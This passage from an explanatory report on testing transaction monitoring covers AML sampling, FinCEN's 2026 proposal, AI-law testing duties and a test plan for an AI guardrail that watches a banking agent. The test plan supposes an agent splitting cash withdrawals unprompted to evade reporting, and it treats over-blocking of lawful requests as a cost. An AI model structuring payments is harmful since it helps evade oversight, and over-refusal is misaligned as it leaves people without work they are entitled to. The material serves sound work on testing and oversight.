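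| Total deposits | Cases in the band | Suspicious, of 100 reviewed | Estimated missed cases | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $18,000 to $20,000 | 400 | 3 | 12 | 3 to 30 |
| $10,000 to $18,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 30 | 1 to 160 |
| Below $10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1,800 |

The analysts found most of their suspicious cases just below the threshold, but the other bands may contain many more in total. Finding nothing in 100 cases from the lowest band is weak evidence that it contains few suspicious cases, because the band is so large. If they reviewed 3,000 cases there and still found nothing, the upper limit on the number of suspicious cases in the band would fall to about 60.

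The results from the top band still help set the threshold. If cases just below the threshold lead to reports about as often as cases just above it, the threshold is too high. U.S. Bank's own samples showed this even more clearly. Conversely, if alerts between $20,000 and $22,000 never lead to a report, a bank has a reason to raise the threshold.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, criticizes current tests for missed cases in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* for only lowering existing thresholds in small steps, such as 10%. In its example, such a test would cover 400 of the 53,400 cases that raised no alert. The group would rather use below-the-line reviews, which examine cases that raised no alert, to try out entirely new detection models.

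It also suggests using reports that began elsewhere, such as with a referral from branch staff, to learn about cases the software missed. Suppose staff referred 50 customers whom the bank later reported, and the software had separately flagged 20 of them. That would suggest the software detects about 40% of such customers. The estimate assumes that staff and software notice the same kinds of customer, which is doubtful because tellers never meet customers who launder money entirely online.

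### Changing scenarios and checking the work

Before replacing a scenario, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same payments. Suppose the old version led to 100 reports last year, and the new one would have led to 95 of those and 30 others. The new version looks better, but according to the Wolfsberg Group, banks design their monitoring so that no past report is "left behind", largely because they think supervisors expect it. The group argues that a system built this way will raise too many alerts. This is persuasive as long as somebody examines the five lost cases. If all five involved human trafficking, the bank might have lost its ability to detect that crime.

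The group also wants regulators to stop expecting banks to run old and new systems in parallel during a changeover. That would save money, but a parallel comparison is one of the few ways to measure a gap in the old system, as TD Bank's presentations showed. The group makes a better suggestion in a footnote, that banks regularly retest the monitoring routines they have switched off.

US law also requires someone independent to test the whole compliance programme. In a rule proposed in April, FinCEN (2026) explains who counts as independent. The tester cannot be the officer in charge of the programme and generally cannot report to that officer. Consultants who helped write the bank's procedures or train its staff may not qualify either. Small banks without an audit department can use employees who don't work on the function being tested, or share a tester with other banks.

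New York's Part 504, a regulation that took effect in 2017, goes further. Banks that the state's Department of Financial Services supervises must test their monitoring from end to end, including how data reach the system, how the bank codes transactions and whether the scenarios work as intended. They must also keep reviewing whether their scenarios and thresholds still suit their risks. Every year the board or a senior officer must certify that the bank complies. This gives whoever signs a strong reason to ask for the test results, though the certification itself adds no information about the monitor.

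In December 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its British transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018. HSBC had not properly tested and updated the settings of its monitoring scenarios, and until 2014 it had not considered whether the scenarios covered the relevant risks. It had also failed to check that the data entering the system were accurate and complete. The bank had monitoring software throughout those eight years, so having a monitor was poor evidence of effective control.

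### What to count

Banks usually judge their monitoring by the number of alerts, the share that lead to reports, and how many published warning signs the scenarios cover. The Wolfsberg Group objects that these figures measure quantity, not whether anybody found the reports useful. A bank can improve its ratio of reports to alerts by reporting weaker cases.

The group's best evidence comes from Germany. In 2022 Germany's financial intelligence unit counted 337,186 suspicion reports and forwarded about 15% of them to law enforcement. According to the feedback it received, 95% of the resulting cases ended without prosecution. If the same was true of all forwarded reports, fewer than one report in 100 led to a prosecution. Prosecutions are a narrow measure, because reports also serve as records, but the figures suggest that few of these reports were useful as leads.

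The group prefers to judge a report's usefulness by direct feedback from the authorities. Where banks don't get any, it suggests looking at how complete the report is, how complex the investigation was, whether it uncovered a network, and whether the subject is a government priority. These measures are weaker, because a complex investigation may be valuable or just slow, and a bank that knew supervisors counted networks could start describing any three connected customers as a network. The group's members also pay for the monitoring, so they have an interest in arguing that much of it is useless. Still, nobody has produced good evidence that usefulness has grown in line with the number of reports.

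### The 2026 US proposals

FinCEN's April proposal would change what supervisors can punish by separating the design of a bank's programme from its operation. The design includes risk assessments, controls, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer based in the United States. The bank would have to carry out that design "in all material respects".

Regulators could still act against any bank with a badly designed programme. If the design was sound, they could take enforcement action or serious supervisory action only for "significant or systemic" failures in how the bank ran it. Bank regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking serious supervisory action and consider its views. Examiners and auditors should not replace a bank's reasonable judgements with their own, but they could check whether the bank allocates resources in line with its risk assessment.

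Under the proposal, a gap as large as TD Bank's would still count as a failure, because FinCEN's examples include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions". It is less clear whether smaller faults would count. If a bank's written design says that analysts will sample below every threshold each quarter, and the bank stops doing so to save money, regulators could take serious action only if they could show that the lapse was significant. If the bank had never promised quarterly sampling, regulators could only question whether the design was reasonable without it, so the proposal gives banks a reason to promise no more than they have to.

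It could also discourage testing, because examiners would consider whether a bank "knows or should know" that a shortage of resources is undermining its programme. U.S. Bank learned this about its own programme by sampling, and then stopped sampling. "Should know" is meant to cover a bank that avoids looking, but an examiner would have to prove what the missing tests would have found.

FinCEN anticipates part of this criticism. It warns that it does not want "paper programs" that satisfy the wording of the rule without detecting crime, and it would count it as a design failure if a bank did not update its design after its risks changed significantly. But the proposal does not settle the dispute about measurement. In 2020 FinCEN considered defining an effective programme partly by whether it gave the government highly useful information. Under the proposed definition, a programme is effective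 if the bank designs it properly and follows the design, which is easier to examine but is weak evidence of results.

The proposal encourages banks to try machine learning and generative AI, and promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase the risk of enforcement. FinCEN also shares banks' concern that existing guidance on managing the risks of statistical models may be too burdensome for this work. Relaxing it somewhat may be sensible for a simple cash threshold, but would be riskier for a machine-learning system, whose rules an auditor cannot simply read.

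FinCEN has dropped an earlier 2024 version, which banks and others had criticised as too prescriptive and likely to add costs without improving results. The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposal but published a matching one in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks were still waiting for a final rule in September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for one. The law firm's late-October review lists no final rule.

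Large penalties have continued in the meantime. Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine in October over illicit finance failures (Meizlish, 2026, *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*). The Financial Action Task Force and two regional bodies also concluded that the United States falls short in fighting money laundering (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). The assessors visited in March (FATF, 2026), a month before FinCEN published its plan, so their conclusion is not a judgement on the proposals.

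### What AI laws ask developers to test

AI developers face much less detailed supervision, and the main testing duties fall on companies that train the largest models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A bank that rents such a model and adds its own guardrail would usually have no duties under these provisions.

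The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, document their attempts to make the models misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attack. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The duties to publish and to follow resemble FinCEN's split between design and operation, and they have a similar weakness, because a company can make its framework easier to follow by promising less.

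Neither the code nor SB 53 limits the share of violations that a safeguard may miss or the share of harmless requests that it may block. They also treat the two errors unequally. A successful attack on a safeguard bears directly on the dangers these rules address, while a classifier that refused half of all toxicologists' questions might break no provision. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, require developers to state a system's accuracy. But a single accuracy figure would not be enough for a monitor, because a program that closed every bank alert would score highly.

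### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

More detailed testing duties would cost more, and small companies would struggle most to pay for them. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, suggest writing some rules now but bringing them into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They call this condition an "automatability trigger".

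Their example is a law against exporting certain models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it substantially easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model does so takes expensive tests with human experts. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test met these conditions:

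| Condition | Illustrative limit |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless models wrongly classed as covered | 1% |
| Covered models missed | 1% |
| Price of testing one model | $10,000 |
| Availability | All regulated firms, on fair terms |
| Output | A summary that a person can easily check |

Unlike the EU code and SB 53, this clause limits both missed dangerous models and false alarms. But the limit on misses would be very hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would need about 300 models known to be dangerous, and the test would have to catch every one. There may never be that many, and building them would itself be hazardous. The limit on false alarms is easier to check. However, if five of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that just met this limit would flag about ten harmless models along with those five.

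O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could arrive before compliance becomes cheap, in which case the law would take effect too late. They also note that someone who wanted to build a dangerous model could use the automated test to guide its training. A related proposal would give some legal protection, such as fewer inspections, to companies that properly use an approved compliance system, but not to those that give the system incomplete information. The bank cases suggest that this condition would need regular checks, because companies often leave out data by accident and do not notice for years.

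Ohm (2025) goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicting that the cost of compliance will fall so close to zero that it will no longer be a serious objection to most new rules. He argues that language models can already do much of the reading, summarising and report writing that regulations require. His prediction excludes the cost of changing a product or giving up a banned activity. He also accepts that AI cannot replace a required board meeting or public consultation, and that cheap compliance might tempt legislators to write laws too complex for people to understand. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than he does.

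Banking offers a partial test of these ideas, because its compliance work has been automated for decades. Software made it far cheaper to check a payment, but total spending is still large. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate of $61 billion a year for financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada, from a company that sells compliance services. Suspicious activity reports also multiplied, because banks checked more as checking got cheaper, and each alert created work for a person.

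The comparison does not refute Ohm. Payments also grew over those years, and fear of fines pushed banks to report more. More importantly, the older software could produce alerts but not investigate them, while a language model can attempt both. If models become reliable enough to close alerts without human review, the cost per report could fall much further. Leading models fell well short of that reliability in the L1 AML Bench test, but they are improving quickly.

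The banking record shows a gap in the proposed trigger. A limit of $10,000 per test does not cap the total cost, because a regulator could later demand a test of every new version of a model. A company that released 200 versions a year could pay $2 million. To cap the burden, a legislature would also have to limit the yearly total. It should also count the harm to people whom the system wrongly flags, which no company's compliance budget would include.

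### A test plan for an AI monitor

The bank whose agent books cash withdrawals could adapt these practices to its guardrail for detecting structuring. The numbers below are starting points for a bank with a few hundred thousand agent runs a month.

| Practice | What the bank does | What calls for action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record matching | Compares every booking with the event trace each day | Any booking without a matching event |
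| Invented violations | Sends 300 through the customer chat before each release | Any miss |
| Invented lawful requests | Sends 3,000, including builders' instalments | More than 15 held or refused |
| Below-the-line sampling | Has people review 300 unflagged runs a month: 100 just below the threshold, 100 further below and 100 from the rest | Any violation, with a wider search for similar ones |
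| Parallel running | Runs a new version silently beside the old one for a month | A kind of violation that only the old version catches |
| Retired rules | Reruns each one on recent traffic every quarter | Any violation that the current rules miss |

If the guardrail catches all 300 invented violations, the bank can be 95% confident that the guardrail misses no more than about 1% of violations *like those*. The invented cases should therefore include withdrawals that the agent splits at the customer's request, withdrawals that it splits unprompted, and withdrawals spread over several conversations or accounts. For the monthly sample, reviewers should see the whole trace but not the guardrail's score.

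Someone who did not build the guardrail should write a separate set of test cases and keep them from the developers, so that the developers cannot tune the guardrail to pass them. That person should not report to the head of the team that runs the guardrail. If a language model helps judge the results, it should come from a different developer than the model inside the guardrail, since similar models may miss the same problems.

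The bank should repeat the tests whenever it gives the agent a new tool, changes the underlying model or opens the service to a new group of customers. Testing once a year would be too infrequent, because the supplier may release several models in that time. The bank should also track how long held bookings wait for an employee and how many turn out to be lawful, because a guardrail can pass every test in the table and still leave a builder without his wages for a week.

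Once a year, a senior officer should sign a statement based on these results, as under Part 504. It should list the activity the guardrail does not cover, the unrepaired faults, and the estimated rates of missed violations and false alarms, with a range for each. If the bank has no estimate of missed violations, the officer should say so rather than substitute the number of alerts.
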